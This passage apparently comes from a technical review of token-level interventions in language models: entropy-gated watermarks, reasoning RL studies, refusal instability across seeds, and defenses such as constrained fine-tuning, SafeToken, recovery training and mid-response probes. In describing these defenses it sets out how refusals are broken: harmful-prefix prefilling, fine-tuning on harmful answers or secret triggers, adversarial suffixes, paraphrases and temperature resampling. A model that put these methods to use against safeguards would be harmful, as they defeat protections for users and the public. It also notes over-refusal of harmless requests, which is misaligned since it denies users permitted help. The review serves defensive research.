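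If entropy means the ordinary kind with natural logarithms, the threshold of 0.695 is also more cautious than it looks, because two candidates can never have an entropy above ln 2, or 0.693. A choice between only "May 12" and "May 21" would stay protected even at 50-50. But a small third candidate can remove the protection, as probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2% give an entropy of 0.75. On the spike entropy scale, with the settings that Lu and colleagues used, the same threshold would leave even a 70-to-30 choice between two tokens unprotected.

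Drift can also open the gate, because the program measures entropy given the preceding text, including words the watermark has already changed. If those changes have weakened the response's link to the passage, a date that was nearly certain in the original response may now have several plausible alternatives. The gate then lets the watermark act on the date when it is most vulnerable to error.

A predictable token can also be false. Ye and colleagues computed the perplexity of individual factual tokens under the unwatermarked model and compared the correct tokens with the incorrect ones. The perplexities of the two groups overlapped heavily, even among the most predictable tokens.

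### Does a gate need a stronger watermark?

SWEET probably loses more because it marks fewer tokens and so has to mark each one more strongly to stay equally detectable. Ye and colleagues set the strength separately for each method, but that alone doesn't establish this explanation, and they did not test it.

Suppose a gate keeps a share f of the tokens, and those tokens carried a share s of the surplus of green tokens over chance. In the z-score formula, the numerator shrinks by a factor of s and the denominator by √f, so with the same bonus

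New z-score = old z-score × s/√f

In Lu and colleagues' calculation, the share of tokens kept (f) is 12% and the share of the surplus kept (s) is 77%, so the z-score more than doubles and the watermark could be weaker. A stronger watermark is needed only if s is below √f. For example, a gate that kept 25% of the tokens and 40% of the surplus would lower the z-score by a fifth.

Questions whose answers are in the prompt could cause that kind of loss, because the detector has to re-estimate entropy from the finished text. A date may have low entropy when the passage is in the prompt but high entropy without it. A detector that lacks the passage would then count many positions that SWEET never marked, and the watermark would need a larger bonus to overcome the added noise.

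A larger bonus would noticeably reduce accuracy at the exposed facts. For example, if three possible dates have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the first is right, the entropy is 0.80. With a random half of the vocabulary green, a bonus of 2 lowers the right date's probability by 8 points on average, and a bonus of 3 by 14. The gate prevents a loss of 1.3 points at each 99-to-1 choice. If using the gate required raising the bonus from 2 to 3, it would preserve accuracy only in responses with more than about four nearly certain facts for each uncertain one.

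The protected columns in the table fit this account. When Ye and colleagues also protected the factual tokens, SWEET lost slightly less than the green-list watermark for all three models. SWEET's extra damage therefore seems to have depended on the facts its gate left unprotected, not on the ordinary words around them.

### Forks in mathematical reasoning

Research on reasoning seems to support the opposite of an entropy gate, because it treats the most uncertain tokens as the important ones. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672, almost exactly the entropy of a 60-to-40 choice. Tokens with high average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often start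 a new line of reasoning. Tokens with low average entropy were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas.

Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", referring only to uncertainty about the next word. Bigelow and colleagues used the same name for tokens where resampling showed a jump in the final answers, which directly tests how much a token affects the outcome.

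To test whether the uncertain tokens mattered, the researchers set one temperature for tokens with entropy above 0.672 and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy more at the uncertain tokens, while raising it did much more harm at the others, where it could turn the output into nonsense. Variety is therefore useful at the uncertain tokens, but the predictable ones matter too, since random changes there can ruin a response. The experiment gives some support to a gate that keeps randomness away from predictable tokens.

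Wang and colleagues then trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers but updating the weights only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on every token, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters, from 61.4% to 64.4% at 14 billion, and from 53.7% to 54.2% at 8 billion. Training the smallest model on the other 80% worked much worse. The largest model's responses also became about a quarter longer, which may explain part of its gain.

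The positions most useful for training are not necessarily those where an intervention does the most damage. A model learns most easily where it already gives some probability to a better alternative. At a nearly certain token, ordinary sampling almost never tries the alternatives, so training has little to compare. An intervention that forces an alternative there could still do great damage.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that entropy is a guide to the positions that matter. It compares three base models with four versions of them trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Given the same prefix, a trained model and its base model differed in their most likely token at only 1–4% of positions. At those positions, the base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere, and the trained model's most likely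 token was usually the base model's second most likely.

The researchers next let each base model write greedily and replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This procedure reproduces the trained model's response word for word, so accuracy necessarily matched the trained model's. In a more informative test, they used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, which affected 1.2–8.3% of tokens. Accuracy equaled the trained model's in one pair, came close in another and improved substantially in the remaining two.

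Much of the possible improvement on these problems was therefore at high-entropy positions. The test used entropy to choose which positions to change and a better model to choose the replacement tokens. It did not measure how much damage a wrong token would do at low-entropy positions.

### Knowledge, function words and context

An entropy gate would work well for truthfulness if facts were mostly in predictable, low-entropy tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that they are in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*. They had a small distilled model write 1,024 responses to mathematics problems, then listed the 100 kinds of token with the highest average entropy and the 100 with the lowest. They judged that the high-entropy tokens concerned reasoning and the low-entropy ones were mostly factual knowledge or word endings. Their training method allows larger changes at high-entropy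 tokens and keeps low-entropy ones closer to the original model.

The method worked, but its success doesn't establish the link to knowledge. In a controlled comparison on Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 67.1% when training included the low-entropy tokens under tight limits and 66.0% when it excluded them. All the benchmarks tested mathematics or code, so none measured whether the model retained its factual knowledge. Liu and colleagues call entropy "only a heuristic proxy" for what a token does.

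Their lists can also be right while many facts remain uncertain. The average entropy for the token "12" combines places where the model copies a number with places where it chooses one. In the Moomin example, the first part of the surname is uncertain, but the rest is nearly certain. Facts can therefore supply many of the low-entropy tokens even though the token that decides each fact has high entropy.

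Liu and colleagues report another problem with fixed thresholds, which is that entropy varies greatly between responses, even to the same prompt. A threshold that classed a fifth of all tokens in a batch as uncertain classed only 4.34% of the tokens in some predictable responses that way. A fixed watermark gate would leave such a response almost unmarked and mark a large part of a less predictable one. Liu and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each response, but a watermarking program can't do this exactly while generating text, because the threshold depends on the entropy of tokens it hasn't generated yet.

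High entropy doesn't reliably identify reasoning either. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that most of the top 1% of tokens by entropy in a 14-billion-parameter model were function terms and formatting, such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. Words like "wait" and "perhaps" were more common among the 1% of tokens the model wrote that had the lowest probability. The two measures differ because entropy depends on all the candidate tokens at a position, not just the one the model wrote.

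Huang and colleagues then filtered out the least plausible of these unlikely words and changed the training method to keep the rest from disappearing. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 60.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training. Protecting the highest-entropy tokens in the same way brought no improvement. Wang and colleagues' method of training on the top fifth of tokens by entropy reached 57.5% in that setup, barely above standard training. But it beat standard training by almost 5 points in a variant that reused each batch of responses for several updates, so the benefit of selecting by entropy depends on the training procedure.

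Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, tested more directly whether entropy is enough. They left the language model Qwen3-4B unchanged and trained small controllers to choose one of four temperatures before each token, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. One controller received only the entropy. Others received the model's internal activations, which carry information about the whole prefix, and some of these also received the number of tokens remaining before the length limit.

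| What the controller saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No controller, greedy decoding | 71.3–72.1% |
| Entropy only | 72.0% |
| Activations | 78.0% |
| Activations and remaining length | 80.8–82.3% |

The entropy-only controller did no better than always choosing the most likely token. Comparing 72% with over 80% slightly overstates what context adds, because part of the gap comes from information about the remaining length. The gap is 6 points when the comparison uses the controller that received only activations. Su and colleagues found that their best controllers were more deterministic at low-entropy tokens, but they could not reduce the controllers' behavior to any simple rule.

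Very different distributions can also have the same entropy, as Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Entropy*. A 50-50 choice between two tokens and a position where one token has 90% and forty others share the remaining 10% equally both have an entropy of 0.69 nats. The leading token's logit margin over its nearest rival is zero in the first case and 5.9 in the second. Adding 2 to one rival's logit lowers the leading token's probability by 38 points in the first case and by only 1.4 points in the second.

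Feng and colleagues therefore select tokens by how far the full distribution at a position differs from the average distribution in the response. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on the top tenth of tokens by this measure. The share of problems these models solved at least once in four attempts was on average 5 percentage points higher than for models trained on the top fifth by entropy. The two methods use different numbers of tokens, so the gain may not come entirely from the better measure. Like the other reasoning studies, this one measured success on problems and did not test which tokens are dangerous to change.

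### When refusals are uncertain

Refusals usually have low entropy, so a gate should protect them better than it protects facts. The exceptions are requests that the model refuses on some runs but not others. *The Instability of Safety* measured how common these are by giving four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku classed each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose responses did not all get the same label across the five seeds.

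| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 20.1% | 22.8% |

Some of this variation comes from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 gave identical responses across all five seeds for 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. Labeling partial help separately also raises the figures. Over all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, the label changed for an average of 24.9% of requests. This falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

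A flip rate of 23.6% doesn't mean that a model refuses only 76% of the time. If the chance of refusal is r and there are only two outcomes, five responses disagree with probability

1 − r⁵ − (1 − r)⁵

At r = 95%, this is already 23%. The same rate could arise if a quarter of the requests were evenly balanced and the model always refused the rest.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the model's uncertainty is concentrated in certain topics. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% had less than 80% agreement across the 20 responses, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The model had probably learned a clear rule for self-harm and a vague one for reproducing a song or a book. The study did not measure entropy, so it is unknown whether a gate would have exposed the inconsistent refusals.

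A safety benchmark can give a stable average despite these flips. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, and scores a model by the share it fulfills. Suppose the outcomes for 88 of the 440 are coin tosses and the rest never change. Two runs would disagree on about 44 instructions, but the changes would roughly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the overall score would be only 1.1 percentage points.

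Average compliance estimates how much unsafe content a model produces over many requests, while the flip rate measures how often a single response is misleading about how the model handles a request. In *The Instability of Safety*, average compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, even though most models flipped most often at that temperature. The individual request matters when a user can ask again, because one compliant answer in several attempts may be enough.

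### What temperature does to a 99-to-1 choice

An uncertain outcome doesn't require an uncertain token. A long response contains many nearly certain choices, and small risks add up. Temperature T changes the odds between two tokens from 99 to 99^(1/T), so the less likely token's probability becomes

1 / (1 + 99^(1/T))

The odds rise to about 709 to 1 at a temperature of 0.7 and fall to about 21 to 1 at 1.5. The table compares these odds with a 60-to-40 choice.

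| Temperature | Unlikely token, 99-to-1 choice | At least one in 100 such choices | Less likely token, 60-to-40 choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 13% | 35.9% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 63% | 40.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 99% | 43.3% |

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 multiplies the chance of sampling the less likely option by 4.5 at a 99-to-1 choice but hardly changes it at a 60-to-40 choice. If 1,000 harmful requests each depended on a single choice that favored refusing over complying by 99 to 1, the expected number of compliant responses would be about 1 at temperature 0.7, 10 at 1.0 and 45 at 1.5. An entropy gate would help here because it would not apply the higher temperature to those choices.

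High temperatures are even riskier with real vocabularies, because small increases in the probabilities of many unlikely tokens add up. If one token has a 99% probability and a thousand others share the remaining 1% equally, entropy is only 0.13, but a temperature of 1.5 lowers the likely token's probability to 68%. This probably explains why Wang and colleagues got nonsense when they raised the temperature at predictable tokens. Top-p or top-k sampling prevents most of the damage by removing the unlikely tokens.

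### Entropy, margin and stake

Entropy helps predict how far an intervention will shift the probabilities, which is one of the two factors in the loss, but it has no fixed relation to the other factor, the stake. The table shows what a gate set at an entropy of 0.695 does at six invented positions.

| Position | Probabilities | Entropy | Margin | Stake | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ways to word the same refusal | 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.09 | None | Zero | Exposes |
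| Three dates, the likeliest right | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 | High | Exposes |
| "Cannot" or "can", harmful request | 60%, 40% | 0.67 | 0.41 | High | Protects |
| Two dates, the likelier right | 99%, 1% | 0.06 | 4.60 | High | Protects |
| Two dates, the likelier wrong | 99%, 1% | 0.06 | −4.60 | High | Protects the error |
| "Cannot" or "can", harmless request | 99%, 1% | 0.06 | −4.60 | High | Protects the over-refusal |

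For truthfulness, low entropy shows that the model puts most of its probability on one token, and a gate will keep that token whether it is right or wrong. High entropy may mean that the model hasn't learned the fact, or that it could phrase the fact in several ways. Margin distinguishes the right date from the wrong one and shows how large a push would reverse their ranking, but only in tests where the answer is known. It can also mislead when the strongest rival is another correct wording, because the margin is then small even though switching to the rival wouldn't make the answer less truthful.

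For refusals of harmful requests, low entropy at the token that determines whether the model refuses is a fairly good sign that a mild intervention will leave the refusal intact. Finding that token is harder, because a model can be nearly certain to produce "I" while it could still either refuse or comply, and a reasoning model may settle on one or the other long before its answer begins.

Entropy is least informative about over-refusal. A model can be equally sure of "cannot" when someone asks how to build a weapon and when a programmer asks how to kill a process, so only a judgment about the request can show which refusal is a mistake. Stake includes that judgment, but measuring it requires someone to judge the request and then resample the response, which is far too slow for a program that must decide at every token whether to intervene.

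## Interventions that protect the decisive positions

A program can act on a good guess about where the stake is high instead of measuring it at every token. Developers can reduce either factor in the loss. They can reduce the shift in probability by leaving the likely decisive positions alone or by intervening only where a response is going wrong, and they can reduce the stake by training the model to recover from a bad token.

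### Fine-tuning that holds the opening in place

Fine-tuning on harmful answers very quickly removes the refusal at the start of a model's responses. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such answers, its share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed far more than those of later ones.

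Their remedy changes the loss for each token from the usual −ln p(y) to

−(2/βₜ) ln σ(βₜ ln(p(yₜ)/p₀(yₜ)))

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the token, p is the current one, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and βₜ sets how firmly training holds position t in place. The resulting gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^βₜ)

The weight starts at 1, so training begins normally. As a token's probability rises above its original value, the weight shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

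| Rise in the token's probability | Weight at token 1 | Weight at tokens 2–5 | Weight from token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twofold | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Tenfold | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Hundredfold | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

The intervention constrains the second to fifth tokens more strongly than the first. This makes sense if a response that starts with "I" can still become either a refusal or compliance, and the next word determines which.

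The constraint applies to the ratio between a token's new and original probabilities, so it restricts increases more for tokens that were originally unlikely. A token that starts at 50% can at most double in probability, so the constraint has little effect on it. A harmful opening that starts at 0.001% would have to become ten thousand times as likely to reach 10%. The model can therefore still learn a new task if the task's answers begin in ways that were already reasonably likely under the original model.

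The table shows the share of harmful responses after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning.

| Training data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
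| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The constraint usually did little harm to task performance. Scores for summaries and database queries stayed within two points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. The exception was school mathematics in Llama-2, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under ordinary fine-tuning, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the improvement.

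A company that sells fine-tuning can require its customers to train with this loss, but anyone who has the weights can train without it. The method also doesn't change what the model does after a bad opening, so if a later intervention forces the model past its refusal, it is as likely to continue from there as before.

### What sparing tokens costs a watermark

A watermark that skips some tokens is harder to detect. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and half of the tokens in the response turn out green. The detector expects 50 green tokens by chance and finds 100, so

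z-score = (100 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 8.2

Now suppose the program spares 40 of the tokens. About 10 of those will be green by chance, and 80 of the other 160 will be green as before. If the detector still counts all 200, it finds 90 green tokens and the z-score falls to 6.5. If it can leave out the spared tokens, it finds 80 green tokens where 40 would be expected by chance, and the z-score is 7.3. In general, sparing a share f of the tokens multiplies the z-score by 1 − f if the detector counts them and by √(1 − f) if it doesn't.

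To restore the detection score to 8.2, the watermark has to make 56% of the remaining tokens green if the detector counts every token, or 53% if it leaves out the spared ones. If the model's probability is spread over many tokens at those positions, the bonus has to rise from 1.10 to 1.35 in the first case or 1.22 in the second. This assumes that the spared tokens carried an average share of the signal. Sparing nearly certain tokens would remove less of it.

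Leaving the first five tokens unwatermarked protects the opening of a refusal and weakens detection only slightly. The z-score falls from 8.2 to 8.0, or to 8.1 if the detector also skips those tokens, which is easy when it has the whole response. Protecting facts weakens detection more, because there are more of them and a detector that has only the finished text may be unable to identify which ones the program spared. In tests by Ye, Hu and colleagues, sparing facts still removed most of the green-list watermark's damage, although altered words earlier in the response continued to do some harm.

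### Keeping a likely token on the green list

Instead of skipping positions, a watermark can favor tokens that the model was likely to choose anyway. Park, Park and colleagues, in *WaterMod*, sort the vocabulary by probability at each step and number the ranks from zero. The even ranks include the most probable token, and the odd ranks include the runner-up. One of these groups becomes the green list and gets a bonus of 1. The program picks the odd group with probability

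(H / H_max)^1.2

where H is the entropy at that position and H_max is the highest entropy possible with that vocabulary.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, H_max is 17.2 bits. A 60-to-40 choice has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the odd group becomes green only 3% of the time. At a 99-to-1 choice, it does so 0.2% of the time. The most likely token therefore nearly always gets the bonus, which raises a 60% token to 80%. Like lowering the temperature, this makes a refusal with a small lead more likely, but it does the same for a mistaken refusal or a false date with a small lead.

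The researchers compared this watermark with the green-list method on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. AUROC here measures how well the detector separates watermarked text from human writing.

| Measure | Green-list | WaterMod |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of news text | 21.96 | 12.58 |
| Correct answers in school mathematics | 51.8% | 53.8% |
| Programming problems solved | 29.9% | 36.8% |
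| AUROC, news | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AUROC, mathematics | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| AUROC, programming | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The detection results need some caution because a high score could partly reflect text that the model finds predictable. The even group almost always wins, so an unwatermarked response that always used the most probable token would also be almost entirely green. People often write the token that a model ranks first too, so human-written mathematics solutions would be expected to score high, but their average z-score was only 0.09. The detector also needs more computation than the green-list one because it has to recompute the model's probabilities at every position.

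A second version of WaterMod hides a message in the text. It sorts the ranks into four groups, and the message determines which group gets the bonus, so the most likely token gets it only about a quarter of the time. The bonus is also larger, at 2.5, and the model answered only 40.3% of the mathematics problems correctly. Park and colleagues treat tokens with neighboring ranks as nearly interchangeable, which is true of "big" and "large" but not of two dates or two numbers. Keeping a likely token on the green list doesn't protect a fact if that token is the wrong number. None of these tests involved refusals or questions about facts in a document.

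### A learned token at the start of the response

Other methods change the decisive position on purpose. The simplest, used by Gu and colleagues, forces every response to start with an ordinary refusal token such as "I". SafeToken, from Yang and colleagues, uses a token that doesn't correspond to any word. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and SafeToken is a new embedding trained to make the model reason safely.

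Training starts from the embedding of "Safety" and uses 1,000 examples. It changes only the 4,096 numbers in the new token's embedding, or 3,584 in the distilled Qwen-7B. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor. The program then inserts the token after every prompt, where the model would otherwise start its reasoning. The table shows the results before and after.

| Model | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | General knowledge |
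|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama-8B | 37.4% → 2.2% | 5.2% → 11.6% | 69.9% → 66.0% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 49.2% → 4.8% | 13.2% → 37.2% | 63.5% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% → 0.0% | 1.6% → 11.2% | 82.8% → 78.5% |

SafeToken increased over-refusal in all three models, but a learned token like this can also help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If every response that isn't harmful counts as a refusal, d′, which measures that ability, rose from 1.95 to 3.2 in the distilled Llama and from 1.14 to 2.0 in the distilled Qwen. The written opening "Let's think about safety first." hardly improved it.

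The loss of capability is harder to judge. General knowledge scores fell by 2 to 4 points, and Qwen3-8B lost 7.5 points on difficult science questions, but scores on a set of 500 mathematics problems stayed the same in one model and rose in the other two.

Yang and colleagues also trained a token to go before the prompt, using the same data and settings. With that token, the distilled Llama gave harmful responses to 41.9% of requests, compared with 2.2% when the token stood at the start of the response. For the distilled Qwen, the figures were 64.9% and 4.8%. Position may not explain the whole gap, because both models did worse with the token before the prompt than with no token. Training may have failed there because the settings didn't suit that position. A fairer comparison would tune the settings separately for each position.

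### Steering at chosen positions

Steering usually adds the same vector at every token, which disturbs many tokens that were already fine. It also works better on some prompts than on others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a vector's effect depends on which other concepts are active in the prompt, and that nobody can fully predict this from the vector. A steering strength that works for most prompts may therefore fail on some.

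The position from which researchers read the vector also affects how well steering works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built vectors for several behaviors, including refusal, and applied them all the same way. Steering with vectors from the last prompt token, just before the model starts to respond, succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over responses that already showed the behavior.

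In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only a short span of tokens, starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token while doing less harm to general ability. It also affected the format of final answers that came after a long stretch of reasoning. They attribute this to later tokens attending to the altered token much as they would attend to an extra instruction in the prompt. They prove that altering a token and adding an instruction can have exactly the same effect on a single attention head, provided that nothing else in the computation changes. Under some conditions, stronger steering at one position can also approximate the effect on attention of weaker steering at several positions.

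### Correcting only activations on the wrong side

A brief intervention at the start of a response may not last if something in the prompt continues to favor the opposite behavior. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told Llama-3.3-70B that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a program, and instructed it to hide the mistake from the user who asked about it.

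They first collected the model's honest and dishonest answers to 50 such scenarios and fitted a linear classifier to the activations. The classifier supplies a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. At each token, the program computes ρ = h · v, which is how far the activation h lies along that direction. If ρ is above m, it leaves the activation alone. If ρ is below m, it makes one of two corrections:

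Target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

Mirror: h′ = h + 2a(m − ρ)v

The first moves the activation to a fixed point s on the honest side. The second reflects the activation across the boundary when a is 1, so the size of the shift depends on how far the activation was on the wrong side. The table compares both with ordinary steering for three invented activations. The boundary is at 0, and s and the ordinary steering strength are both 2.

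| Before steering | Ordinary steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary steering leaves the worst activation on the wrong side of the boundary and pushes the good one further from it for no benefit. The mirror method barely changes the borderline activation.

All three methods restored much of the model's honesty, with scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100. Selecting tokens wasn't necessary for that, but it helped preserve the model's other abilities. Ordinary steering did the most damage to general ability and made the model repeat itself heavily in long conversations. The mirror method did the least damage, and the target method came close, except that it reduced Llama's ability somewhat when steering for honesty. The honesty direction also worked on problems that didn't come from the prompt, including in a model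 that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned.

This kind of honesty means reporting information the model has already been given. A steering vector can't supply a date the model doesn't have. The boundary also doesn't identify decisive positions, because an activation can be on the wrong side of it at a token where the choice doesn't matter.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, tested selection more directly by giving every method the same budget, meaning the share of tokens it could steer. One of their methods steers the tokens whose activations are least in line with the desired behavior. The other also considers how the response has been going. It steers each token with probability

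p₀ + k₁e + k₂ē

where e is how far the current activation falls short of the desired level, ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, and the other terms are constants. If each new shortfall has a weight of 0.1 in that average, one bad token with a shortfall of 1 raises ē by 0.1, while ten in a row raise it to 0.65. A response that keeps drifting therefore gets more steering than one with a single odd word.

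With equal budgets, these two methods changed behavior more than the alternatives, which included choosing tokens at random or by high entropy. The running average helped most when the budget was small. This is good evidence that a direct measure of the behavior selects better positions than entropy does, at least for toxicity and emotional tone. Eshraghi and colleagues didn't test refusals or factual accuracy, which may depend on far fewer tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) goes further by setting a separate steering strength for each token, to imitate how a written instruction changes the activations.

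### Training a model to recover from a bad start

All the methods so far leave the opening as decisive as it was. Qi and colleagues also tried to make it less decisive by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers that break off and turn into refusals. Each example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal, and the model is trained to produce only the refusal. In half the examples k is 0, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. They used 256 harmful requests and, to keep the model helpful, mixed in ordinary instructions paired with answers the model had given before this training.

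The researchers then started the model's response with tokens from a harmful answer and let the model continue. The table shows the share of harmful responses.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

V after five bad tokens rose from 58% to 97% if any harmless response counts as good. A bad opening now does very little damage, so an intervention that shifts the opening should do little damage too. In another test that supports this, an attack that tries many temperatures and truncation settings until one produces a harmful response succeeded on 54.9% of requests before the training and 11.3% after it. The model's answers to ordinary instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time after the training and 51.8% before it, a difference within sampling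 error.

This training teaches recovery near the beginning. Lyu and colleagues extended it to the rest of the response by inserting 50 tokens of a harmful answer at 32 random places in a refusal. For each place, they computed

Φ = average ln p(next harmful tokens) − average ln p(refusal)

with the refusal being whichever of four stock restarts the model found most likely. A high Φ means that the model would rather continue the harmful text than return to refusing. They then trained the model to refuse from the place with the highest Φ, so that each training step worked on the model's weakest point.

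The table compares this with training on bad openings alone, again for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last two rows show tests with a harmful span at a random point in a refusal.

| Harmful text | Ordinary refusal training | Recovery from a bad opening | Recovery at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens at the start | 75.3% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 100 tokens at the start | 84.3% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| 25 tokens inside a refusal | 76.6% | 18.4% | 2.7% |
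| 100 tokens inside a refusal | 85.8% | 34.3% | 5.9% |

Each kind of training worked best against the kind of failure it covered. Training on insertions protected the start of a response slightly less in Llama-2, and in Gemma-2-9B the share of harmful responses with 25 tokens at the start was 13.8% instead of 7.1%. Training on insertions could therefore be a poor choice for mild interventions, which rarely turn a refusal harmful halfway through, but it makes more sense for a system that bans or forces tokens.

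Neither method teaches a model to recover from a mistaken refusal, because the training examples only lead toward refusing. If a programmer asks how to kill a process and the model begins "I cannot", this training doesn't help it change course and answer.

### Checking for harm during the response

Recovery training also becomes less effective deep into a harmful answer and after further training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with Qi and colleagues' method. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused to continue in only 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction training reduced its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

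Their alternative leaves the weights alone and checks the response at regular intervals. It relies on the fixed marker that opens the model's turn in a chat. During safety training, refusals usually come right after this marker, so inserting it again partway through a response can prompt the model to reconsider. There are two versions:

- **Lookahead.** The program copies the response so far, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the program stops the response and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and carries on.
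- **Probe.** The program adds the marker and reads the activations there. A linear classifier, trained on about 30,000 conversations, decides whether the response is harmful.

The next table shows the share of harmful responses that each method stopped in Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens, as a range over four benchmarks.

| Method | Responses stopped |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% |
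| Lookahead | 79–94% |
| Probe | 99.7–100% |

Lookahead also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% after 500 harmful tokens. Without it, the rate was below 25% after only 100 harmful tokens. The probe still stopped more than 99% of responses after 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as unlocking the model's own alignment. The probe's results could equally mean that the model's activations contain enough information to build a very good detector of harmful text. The probe worked almost perfectly even in a distilled DeepSeek model that seldom refused when given the marker. Which description is right hardly matters to an operator who wants to stop harmful responses.

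Each check takes about 25 milliseconds because it reuses computation the model has already done. A separate safety classifier took nearly 500 milliseconds for a response of 10,000 tokens. Unlike lookahead, the probe requires access to the model's activations, which many commercial services don't provide. Some harmful text can also reach the user before the next check.

### Attacks and over-refusal

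An adversarial prompt is a request rewritten, often by a program, to get past a model's refusals. The program might, for example, search for a string of nonsense that makes the model comply when added to the request. The table shows how often these attacks succeed with and without each method.

| Method | Model and attack | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeToken | Distilled Llama-8B, nonsense string | 62.0% | 25.3% |
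| SafeToken | Distilled Llama-8B, disguised requests | 50.8% | 23.2% |
| Recovery from a bad opening | Llama-2-7B-Chat, nonsense string | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Recovery at any point | Llama-2-7B-Chat, nonsense string | 34.5% | 2.5% |
| Any-Depth probe | Gemma-2-9B, average of four attacks | Above 50% | 2% |

SafeToken protected far better against plainly worded requests than against adversarial prompts, a gap large enough to matter even though the benchmarks differ. Yang and colleagues suggest that adversarial prompts act earlier, by changing the model's judgment of whether the request is harmful. A token that prompts the model to consider safety can't help much if the model then judges the request safe. Training models to recover from bad openings has a similar weakness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one attack that paraphrases requests succeeded against the recovery-trained Gemma 94% of the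 time, compared with 92% for the original model.

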